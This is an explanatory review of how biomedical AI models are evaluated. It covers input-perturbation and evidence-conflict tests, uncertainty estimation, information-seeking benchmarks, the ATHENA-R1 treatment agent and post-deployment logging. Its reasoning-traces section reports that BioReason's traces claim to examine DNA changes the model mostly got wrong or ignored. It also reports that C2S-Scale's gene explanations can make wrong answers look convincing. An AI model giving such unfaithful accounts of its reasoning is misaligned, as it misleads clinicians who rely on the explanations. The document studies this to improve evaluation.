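The first test, perturbation, changes one input and leaves the others alone. BioReason, which predicts the disease that a genetic variant contributes to, had an accuracy of 0.847 on 1,449 questions. When the team shuffled the letters of the DNA, its accuracy stayed at 0.847, but 101 answers (7.0%) changed. Of these, 35 went from right to wrong, 36 from wrong to right, and 30 from one wrong answer to another. Repeating the original prompt changed no answers, so the shuffling caused these changes, but having the correct DNA sequence did not make BioReason more accurate overall.

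Results for BioReason-Pro, which predicts what a protein does, were similar. Shuffling the protein sequence changed the list of predicted functions for 46.8% of 14,102 proteins, but about as many lists got better as got worse. ChatNT, by contrast, depends on its DNA input. Its accuracy at detecting splice donors, the sites where a cell starts to cut a section out of a gene's RNA copy, fell from 0.988 to 0.502, which is no better than guessing because half of the test sequences contained such a site.

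A shuffled sequence resembles nothing in nature, so it could disrupt a model's output for reasons that have little to do with the task. The second test, evidence conflict, avoids this problem by combining real inputs from different genomes, proteins or cells. In one version, BioReason received DNA from one case and gene and pathway text from another. It named the disease that matched the text in 97.9% of conflicts.

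BioReason-Pro followed the text in 99.7% of conflicts. That text was a list of likely functions that another model, GO-GPT, had predicted from the protein sequence. BioReason-Pro's answers therefore still depend indirectly on the sequence, but it seems mostly to pass on GO-GPT's predictions.

| Model | Biological input | Effect of disrupting it | Input followed in conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioReason | DNA | Accuracy stays at 0.847 | Text, 97.9% |
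| BioReason-Pro | Protein sequence | Score goes from 0.855 to 0.856 | Text, 99.7% |
| ChatNT | DNA | Accuracy falls from 0.988 to 0.502 on splice donors | Not tested, as it gets no text about the sequence |
| Prot2Text-V2 | Protein sequence | Score falls by 0.177 when the protein's name and species are hidden | Sequence, 97.0% |
| C2S-Scale 27B | List of a cell's active genes, most active first | Accuracy falls from 0.446 to 0.351 | Gene list, 93.7% |
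| CellWhisperer | Gene activity in a cell | Score falls from 0.98 to 0.53 on one set of immune cells | Gene activity, 96.1% |

So four of the six models do use their biological inputs. Zitnik Lab's *Research Directions* answers "Often not" to the question of whether such models use them, which is fair for two of the six but too broad for the field as a whole. Another caveat about the BioReason result is that the original model may behave differently from the versions tested. Its developers had not released a trained version, so the team used versions from an earlier study led by Fesser.

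The third test checks whether the neglected representation contained anything useful. A linear probe, which is a very simple model, predicts the answer from the representation alone. If it succeeds, the representation contained information that the language model failed to use. For BioReason, the team used 165 questions in which identical text went with different diseases, so that the DNA could make a difference. The probe scored 0.735, against 0.708 for a predictor that used only the text, a difference of four or five questions. Of the 165 questions, 98 concerned a single gene.

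The evidence is stronger for BioReason-Pro. Within families of related proteins, a probe was much better than the full model at identifying those that bind DNA (0.898 against 0.736, where 0.5 is chance). The probe and the model were close on the other two properties, enzyme activity and location in the cell. A probe also can't show how a language model could use the information the probe finds.

### Reasoning traces

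The fourth test compares a model's reasoning trace with its inputs and its final answer. BioReason's traces begin by stating which DNA letter changed. On 111 questions about a single-letter change, the main version stated the correct change 7.2% of the time. It gave the same change, from T to C, in all 145 traces the team checked, even when the DNA was shuffled. A reader who trusted the trace would think the model had examined the DNA.

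BioReason-Pro's traces had a different fault, in that they sometimes described a function that the final answer left out. The team looked at 53 conflicts in which the protein-family text implied a function missing from GO-GPT's list. The final answer omitted that function in all 53, including 23 in which the trace had described it in the model's own words.

The team asked C2S-Scale, a model that identifies cell types, to name the genes that supported each answer. Only 10.6% of the genes it named were markers of the cell's true type, less than the 16.2% expected from a random draw. Most of the others were genes for ribosomes, which make the cell's proteins. Among the first five genes it named, 21.6% were markers of the true type. But when the model chose the wrong cell type, its first five genes often included markers of that wrong type, so the explanation could make the mistake more convincing.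 Asking for an explanation also lowered accuracy from 0.45 to 0.41.

The lab collected expert ratings of reasoning traces from its treatment agent, ATHENA-R1. An expert can judge whether a trace is medically sound but can't tell from reading it what produced the answer.

### Further training and an attempted remedy

Developers usually train these models first with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked examples, and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Reinforcement learning raised BioReason's accuracy from 0.823 to 0.847. With shuffled DNA, the fine-tuned version scored 0.814, while the version also trained with reinforcement learning still scored 0.847, so it gained nothing from the real sequence. Fang and colleagues found no consistent link between accuracy and use of the DNA across 42 versions of BioReason. In one case, a larger model did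 use its input more. C2S-Scale's accuracy rose from 0.366 with 2 billion parameters to 0.446 with 27 billion, and the larger version also lost more accuracy when the team removed the most informative genes.

The most likely reason for BioReason's behaviour is its training data. A table that matched each gene name with its most common disease in the training set scored 0.932 on the test questions. When the gene name is enough to answer correctly, training does little to make a model use the DNA. BioReason and BioReason-Pro always had such helpful text during training. The other four models had none or, in the case of Prot2Text-V2, had the protein's name and species each hidden 80% of the time. Fang and colleagues present this only as an observation, because the six models differ in many other ways.

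As a remedy, they trained BioReason to state the changed DNA letters before naming the disease. It then got the letters right on 67.1% of held-out questions, compared with 8.0% without this training. Shuffling the DNA reduced the figure to 12.2%, so the model was now using the sequence. But 135 of the 145 held-out questions involved genomes that were also in the training set. On genomes it had not seen, the model was right 14.8% of the time, while always guessing the most common change would have scored 11.1%. Most of the improvement was therefore probably memorisation. SPECTRA was designed to expose this kind of overlap between training and test data.

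The new skill also did not help much with disease prediction, where shuffling the DNA lowered accuracy by only 0.021. Fang and colleagues suggest rewarding models for responding correctly when a biological input changes, but they have not tested this. Hiding the text for part of the training, as Prot2Text-V2's developers did, would be another obvious thing to try.

### The objection from health care

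Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current explanation methods are unlikely to provide trust, transparency or protection against bias when a doctor has to decide about an individual patient. They want developers to validate models rigorously instead, on data from their own hospitals and from others. Beam belongs to the same Harvard department as Zitnik.

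The problem is most serious for individual patients because an explainer that is faithful on average can still fail in a particular case, and the doctor cannot easily tell when it has. Babic and colleagues made a similar argument the same year in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, which warns against requiring after-the-fact explanations for black-box medical devices. According to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, they call the false sense of insight these explanations give "ersatz understanding".

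The lab's findings support much of this. GNNExplainer did no better than random edges on some datasets, BioReason's traces described a DNA change it had mostly got wrong, and TxGNN's paths raised experts' confidence without clearly making them better at rejecting wrong predictions. These results don't give doctors a good reason to act on an explanation for an individual patient. Zitnik's 2024 remark that not all medical AI is a black box needs qualifying, because an explanation makes a model more open only if the explanation has passed a test of faithfulness.

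But the findings also show that ordinary validation can miss whether a model uses its biological inputs. BioReason scored 0.847, and more questions of the same kind would not have revealed that the DNA contributed almost nothing. Perturbation and evidence-conflict tests did reveal it, and they fit the approach of Ghassemi and colleagues fairly well because they check what a model does without relying on its explanations. A hospital could ask for these tests alongside the usual accuracy figures.

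Explanations are more useful to a scientist who is choosing an experiment, because the experiment will test the idea before any patient depends on it. TxGNN's path for amyl nitrite includes a gene, NPR1, so a biologist can check whether the drug affects water balance through that gene before planning anything more expensive. The path may also contain an outdated or doubtful fact that a specialist would spot immediately. A useful first check is whether removing the path's edges lowers the drug's ranking. If the ranking stays the same, the prediction did not depend on NPR1, and an experiment on that gene would not test the basis for the prediction.

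## Uncertainty, clinical context and evaluation by experts

Doctors can't check every answer a medical AI system gives, so it helps to know which ones are most likely to be wrong. In the 2024 *Cell* perspective, Gao and colleagues argue that a good estimate of an agent's uncertainty could trigger a safety measure, such as stopping early, taking a safe action chosen in advance, or handing the decision to a person. But the overconfident agents they describe will rarely trigger these measures.

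### Estimating uncertainty

In 2024 there was no standard way to estimate the uncertainty of large language models. One common approach is to ask a model the same question several times and treat agreement between the answers as confidence. This measures consistency, but a biased model can repeatedly give the same wrong answer. Gao and colleagues add that such methods test only one trained model. Other versions might fit the training data equally well but give different answers about the same patient.

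Conformal prediction turns a model's output into a list of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Suppose a model gives each possible diagnosis a probability, and researchers have 99 earlier patients with known diagnoses whose data were not used to train it. Each patient's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis. The researchers sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th, since (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that score is 0.85, the list for a new patient includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15. The list's length suggests how uncertain the prediction is, so a doctor who sees five diagnoses instead of one has good reason to ask a specialist.

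The 90% guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. But it assumes the new patient is exchangeable with the earlier ones, meaning roughly that all 100 could have arrived in any order. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. The guarantee is also only an average. If the list contains the right diagnosis for 95% of 900 patients with common diseases and 45% of 100 patients with rare ones, the overall rate is still 90%. Gao and colleagues note that critics object to how the method calibrates confidence levels and to its sensitivity to its statistical assumptions. They also think no default method exists partly because uncertainty estimates are hard to evaluate.

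Overconfidence was still a problem in 2026. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Maximin Lange of King's College London and colleagues found that language models gave unfamiliar patients the same confidence scores as textbook cases. In a February 2026 interview with Harvard Medical School, Zitnik asked for models that say "I don't know" when they are not confident. A test of this ability should report how often a model declines to answer as well as how often it is right, because a model could reach high accuracy by answering only the easy questions.

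### Asking for missing information

A model that says "I don't know" is more useful if it can also name the information it needs. Zitnik and six other researchers from Harvard and Google DeepMind tested this ability in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026). They introduced MT-InfoSeek, a set of 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. Each problem leaves out facts that the model must ask for.

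The number of facts needed to guarantee an answer is called k. Suppose a hidden animal can swim and is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. The model can always identify it by asking whether it has gills, whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers, so k is 3. If the animal is a shark, the question about gills is enough.

The team reused the same problems with different hidden answers, creating 9,006 tasks, so that a model could not succeed by always guessing the most likely answer. On MediQ, an earlier medical benchmark, a model with 30 billion parameters guessed correctly in roughly 60–70% of cases before asking any questions. Huang and colleagues therefore also measured "final sufficiency", whether the facts a model has collected leave only one possible answer.

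On the logic problems, models almost always detected that facts were missing, but they underestimated how many. When two facts were missing, they guessed too low a number more than four times as often as too high. No model picked the exact set of missing facts more than 40% of the time when two were missing, or more than 20% when three were. Telling the models how many facts were missing helped only modestly. They solved the problems correctly when given all the facts, so their weakness was in asking for information.

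Stopping too early did more harm than asking a bad first question, which was often harmless. For 12 of 14 models, interactions with a bad first question and a good second one led to sufficient information almost as often as those with a good first question, with rates within five percentage points of each other.

The medical tasks come from decision trees in clinical guidelines and textbooks. With pelvic pain, for example, a doctor first needs to know whether the pain is acute or chronic, because this determines the next examination. Models that collected facts in the wrong order were less accurate, even when they eventually had all the necessary ones. Giving them the decision trees raised accuracy substantially but did not remove all the errors.

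The clearest figures come from logic puzzles, so they may not apply directly to a clinic. MT-InfoSeek also treats every question as equally burdensome, whereas asking about pain takes seconds and a biopsy carries risks. A doctor may be right to start treatment before having all the facts. But the general finding agrees with other research. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) describes studies in which performance fell when models had to ask follow-up questions, manage incomplete information or revise decisions.

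### Contextual errors

A patient's record can also look complete but lack a crucial fact. *One Patient, Many Contexts* (Li, Reis and colleagues, 2025) discusses the contextual errors that can result. Zitnik co-authored this perspective article, which *Nature Medicine* published in February 2026 as *Scaling medical AI across clinical contexts*. It attributes the errors mainly to distribution shift between hospitals or regions and to training on general literature and exam-style questions that leave out much of real care.

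For example, a patient with a rare disease has neurological and lung symptoms, and sees a neurologist and a pulmonologist. Each specialist considers the usual causes in their own field, and both may miss a disease that affects the two systems. A model trained on data from separate specialties can make the same mistake.

The example about geography is an international score for organ function. If the model does not properly account for local disease rates and access to care, patients with similar health could get different scores only because of where they live. But Li and colleagues also want the score to reflect regional conditions, for instance by recommending a hospital stay where follow-up care is hard to get. A difference between regions can therefore be an error or a sensible adjustment, and a benchmark would need local experts to decide which it is.

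In the third example, a patient who has not followed up on a referral to a cancer specialist arrives at an emergency department with severe symptoms. The patient may live far away, lack childcare or be unable to take time off work, so a reminder to book the appointment may not help. Li and colleagues suggest a chatbot that monitors symptoms at home and reports to the medical team. This may help with communication, but the patient still has to reach the specialist, so transport or a remote appointment would address the problem more directly.

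The proposed solution is context switching, in which a model adapts to the specialty, place and patient while in use, without retraining. It requires changes in three areas:

- **Data:** Developers would collect records that reflect regional differences, conversations between patients and different health workers, and a library of example prompts for many specialties and diseases.
- **Model design:** A model would choose the most useful information available. It might classify a tumour from tissue images when it has them, and from laboratory results and notes when it does not. A system could also call on specialised agents for different clinical roles.
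- **Benchmarks:** Tests would include new combinations of data and measure whether advice follows local guidelines, whether referrals reach the right specialist and whether patients attend their appointments.

Li and colleagues also propose using a population's trust in a model as an indicator of its accuracy, which is a weak measure because people can trust a model that is wrong. They describe a research programme and do not test whether context switching reduces errors. They also concede that controlling the overlap between training and test data, as SPECTRA does, may not be feasible for very large models.

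### ATHENA-R1 on benchmarks

The lab's treatment agent, ATHENA-R1, has been evaluated in several ways, including on TreatmentPC, a benchmark of 456 cases that Gao, Noori and colleagues (2026) describe in *An AI agent for treatment reasoning over a biomedical tool universe*. In each case, several drugs treat the disease, but the right answer depends on the patient, because pregnancy, another illness or another medicine may make some of the drugs unsuitable.

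ATHENA-R1 is built on Qwen3-8B, a small language model. It works in steps and can call 212 tools to look up drug labels, interactions, side effects and other medical information. The team first trained it on 85,340 reasoning traces generated by other AI agents, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, evidence gathering and proper tool use.

ATHENA-R1 got 82.9% of the TreatmentPC cases right, and OpenAI's GPT-5 got 72.2%. Both wrote free-form answers, and a separate copy of GPT-5 matched each answer to one of the options. When ATHENA-R1 matched its own answers to the options, it scored 74.8%, only about 12 more correct cases than GPT-5, a difference that could easily be chance. The first comparison is fairer because the same method scored both models. But changing the method lowered ATHENA-R1's score by 8.1 percentage points, most of its 10.7-point lead.

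Access to the tools did not help GPT-5. It scored 66.9% when they were optional, using them in 1% of cases, and 70.2% when it had to use them. This suggests that a model needs training to use such tools well. But ATHENA-R1 was also trained on material similar to the benchmark, since both its training data and the benchmark draw on labels from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, so the result does not show that ATHENA-R1 would beat current leading models. General models have also done well against specialised medical tools. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports a study in which a GPT model scored 88.0% on realistic healthcare scenarios, compared with 62.6% for the clinical tool OpenEvidence.

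### What the experts preferred

For rare diseases, 23 evaluators from a network of patient and research organisations made 110 blinded comparisons between ATHENA-R1 and another model. They included clinicians, researchers and patient advocates. The other model was usually Qwen3-8B, the base model for ATHENA-R1, so the comparisons show what the tools and training added but give little evidence of how ATHENA-R1 compares with the best alternatives. There were too few comparisons with models other than Qwen3-8B for a statistical test.

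The experts preferred ATHENA-R1 on all eight criteria, but by very different margins. They preferred it in 95.5% of comparisons for traceability, meaning how well they could follow its reasoning, and in 58.2% for accuracy of content. On accuracy, another 18.2% of comparisons were tied, and in the remaining 26 (23.6%) the experts preferred the other model or thought neither did well. ATHENA-R1's lowest average rating, 3.76 out of 5, was for possibility of harm.

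So the training improved the visible reasoning far more reliably than the content. In a clinic, a clear list of sources may persuade a doctor to accept a bad recommendation. Reasoning traces can also be unfaithful, as the tests of BioReason showed. But a trace with real citations gives the doctor something to check, unlike an unsupported answer.

### Three hospital cases

Three physicians also rated ATHENA-R1's answers on three cases based on real hospital patients. The first patient had kidney problems after heart surgery, and ATHENA-R1 recommended the blood-pressure drug enalapril over the patient's previous drug, lisinopril. The physicians' average ratings were 3.50, 3.38 and 3.50 out of 5.

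The second patient took the blood thinner warfarin and had an infection after a knee operation. ATHENA-R1 flagged an interaction between warfarin and the proposed antibiotic, levofloxacin, and suggested alternatives. The averages for this case were 2.75, 3.63 and 4.25.

The physicians disagreed most about the third patient, who had severe asthma and had just had a heart attack. Two gave average ratings of 4.75 and 4.38, and the third gave 2.17. ATHENA-R1 correctly ruled out the beta-blocker propranolol because it can narrow the airways, and recommended metoprolol, bisoprolol or carvedilol. But carvedilol can also narrow the airways, and under its US label, patients with asthma should not take it. ATHENA-R1 made this mistake even though its tools include searches of drug labels. The published ratings don't show whether the third physician objected to carvedilol.

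Gao and colleagues write that every reviewer gave every case at least 4 for task success, with an average of 4.63 over nine ratings. That average is possible with eight whole-number ratings but not with nine, so one was probably missing. Either way, three patients are too few to estimate how often the agent gives good advice.

ATHENA-R1 does not quantify its uncertainty, which Gao and colleagues list as a limitation. They point out that physicians disagreed most when guidelines gave no clear answer, and that an uncertainty estimate would be most valuable in such cases. The agent therefore lacks the signal proposed in the 2024 perspective for stopping an agent or calling in a person. For now, a doctor has to review all its recommendations with similar care.

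### Predictions checked in health records

In the last evaluation, ATHENA-R1 predicted side effects that might arise from a particular combination of two diseases and a drug. The team chose six predictions with little or no earlier evidence and checked them against the health records of 5.4 million people. An odds ratio above 1 means the side effect was more common in the group predicted to be at risk, after adjusting for age, sex, socioeconomic status and use of outpatient care.

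| Patients and drug | Predicted side effect | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure and gout, beta-blockers | Acute kidney failure | 1.84 (1.69–2.00) |
| High blood pressure and gout, beta-blockers | High potassium | 1.78 (1.59–2.00) |
| Diabetes and narrowed heart arteries, DPP-4 inhibitors | Liver cancer | 1.48 (1.17–1.88) |
| High blood pressure and gout, diuretics | Squamous cell cancer | 1.08 (0.66–1.78) |
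| High cholesterol and an underactive thyroid, statins | Liver failure | 1.04 (0.68–1.58) |
| Diabetes and chronic kidney disease, metformin | Respiratory failure | 1.00 (0.92–1.07) |

Three of the six predictions had support after adjustment, with intervals entirely above 1. The first two are not fully independent, because they concern the same patients and failing kidneys remove less potassium from the blood. The analysis did not adjust directly for earlier kidney function, which affects both the choice of beta-blocker and the risk of kidney failure. Comparisons with unrelated conditions showed no increase in risk, but they cannot rule out this source of bias. The three results justify further study but do not show that the drugs caused harm. The agent gave no confidence levels that might have separated the three supported predictions from the others.

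### Monitoring after deployment

Even a thorough evaluation before deployment covers only the patients and conditions that researchers could study. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) therefore designed the MedLog protocol to track models in use. Each use of a model produces a record with nine fields: technical details (such as the time), the model and its version, the user, the patient or other subject, the input, internal material (such as reasoning traces or confidence scores), the output, the outcome and any feedback. Hospitals can add outcomes later, and MedLog keeps a record even if the model fails to produce an answer.

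The 2026 version of the paper reports four pilots.

| Place | What the AI did | Patients | Records | One finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bern | Warned of circulatory or respiratory failure in intensive care | 212 | 223,840 | 16.5% of alarms came in the first hour after admission |
| Ho Chi Minh City | Predicted severe tetanus from a wearable sensor | 15 | 3,406 | Alerts stayed frequent while patients recovered |
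| San Diego | Extracted information for reports on sepsis care | 60 | 3,766 | Repeated answers agreed 95.4% of the time on average |
| New York | Predicted missed appointments | 791,319 | 2,914,264 | Predictions were less accurate in severe weather |

The most serious fault appeared in Bern, where the model's risk estimate fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as the time since a patient's last laboratory test rose from under 2 hours to over 22 hours. This happened even in patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. The model had partly learned to use a recent test as a proxy for doctors' concern, so a low score could mean only that nobody had tested the patient lately. Its developers had looked for this problem before deployment and found only a minor effect, but their check excluded the times when measurements were missing.

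In the New York records, the model was poorly calibrated for the small group of evening appointments. It predicted that 31.7% of patients would miss them, but 58.5% did. Evening visits made up only 0.07% of all predictions, so predicting every one correctly would hardly have changed the overall score. Women's health appointments were much more common in the evening than at other times, which is a clear case of distribution shift.

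A model can also change the care that produces its data. In Bern, 74% of patients had a lactate blood test within the four hours after an alarm, compared with 60% in the four hours after comparison times. Doctors may have been responding to the alarms, or may have noticed the same deterioration themselves. If the alarms did change their behaviour, the model now receives different data from those it was trained on, and the results of its earlier evaluations become less relevant.

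The pilots were better at finding faults than at showing benefits to patients. The San Diego figure measures how consistent the model's answers were with each other, so it could be high even if many answers were wrong. In Bern, the hospital stopped sending doctors alarms generated in the first hour after admission, because alarm rates in that hour were about the same for patients who later deteriorated and those who stayed stable. This change should reduce distraction, but the hospital needs to keep checking that it does not delay care for anyone.

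Logs contain sensitive information about patients and staff, so Noori and colleagues recommend strict access rules and selective storage. They also write that hospitals need to decide who owns the system, which events clinicians review and how staff respond to repeated failures. Without those decisions, a hospital could record falling risk scores like those in Bern, and its doctors could still treat them as good news.
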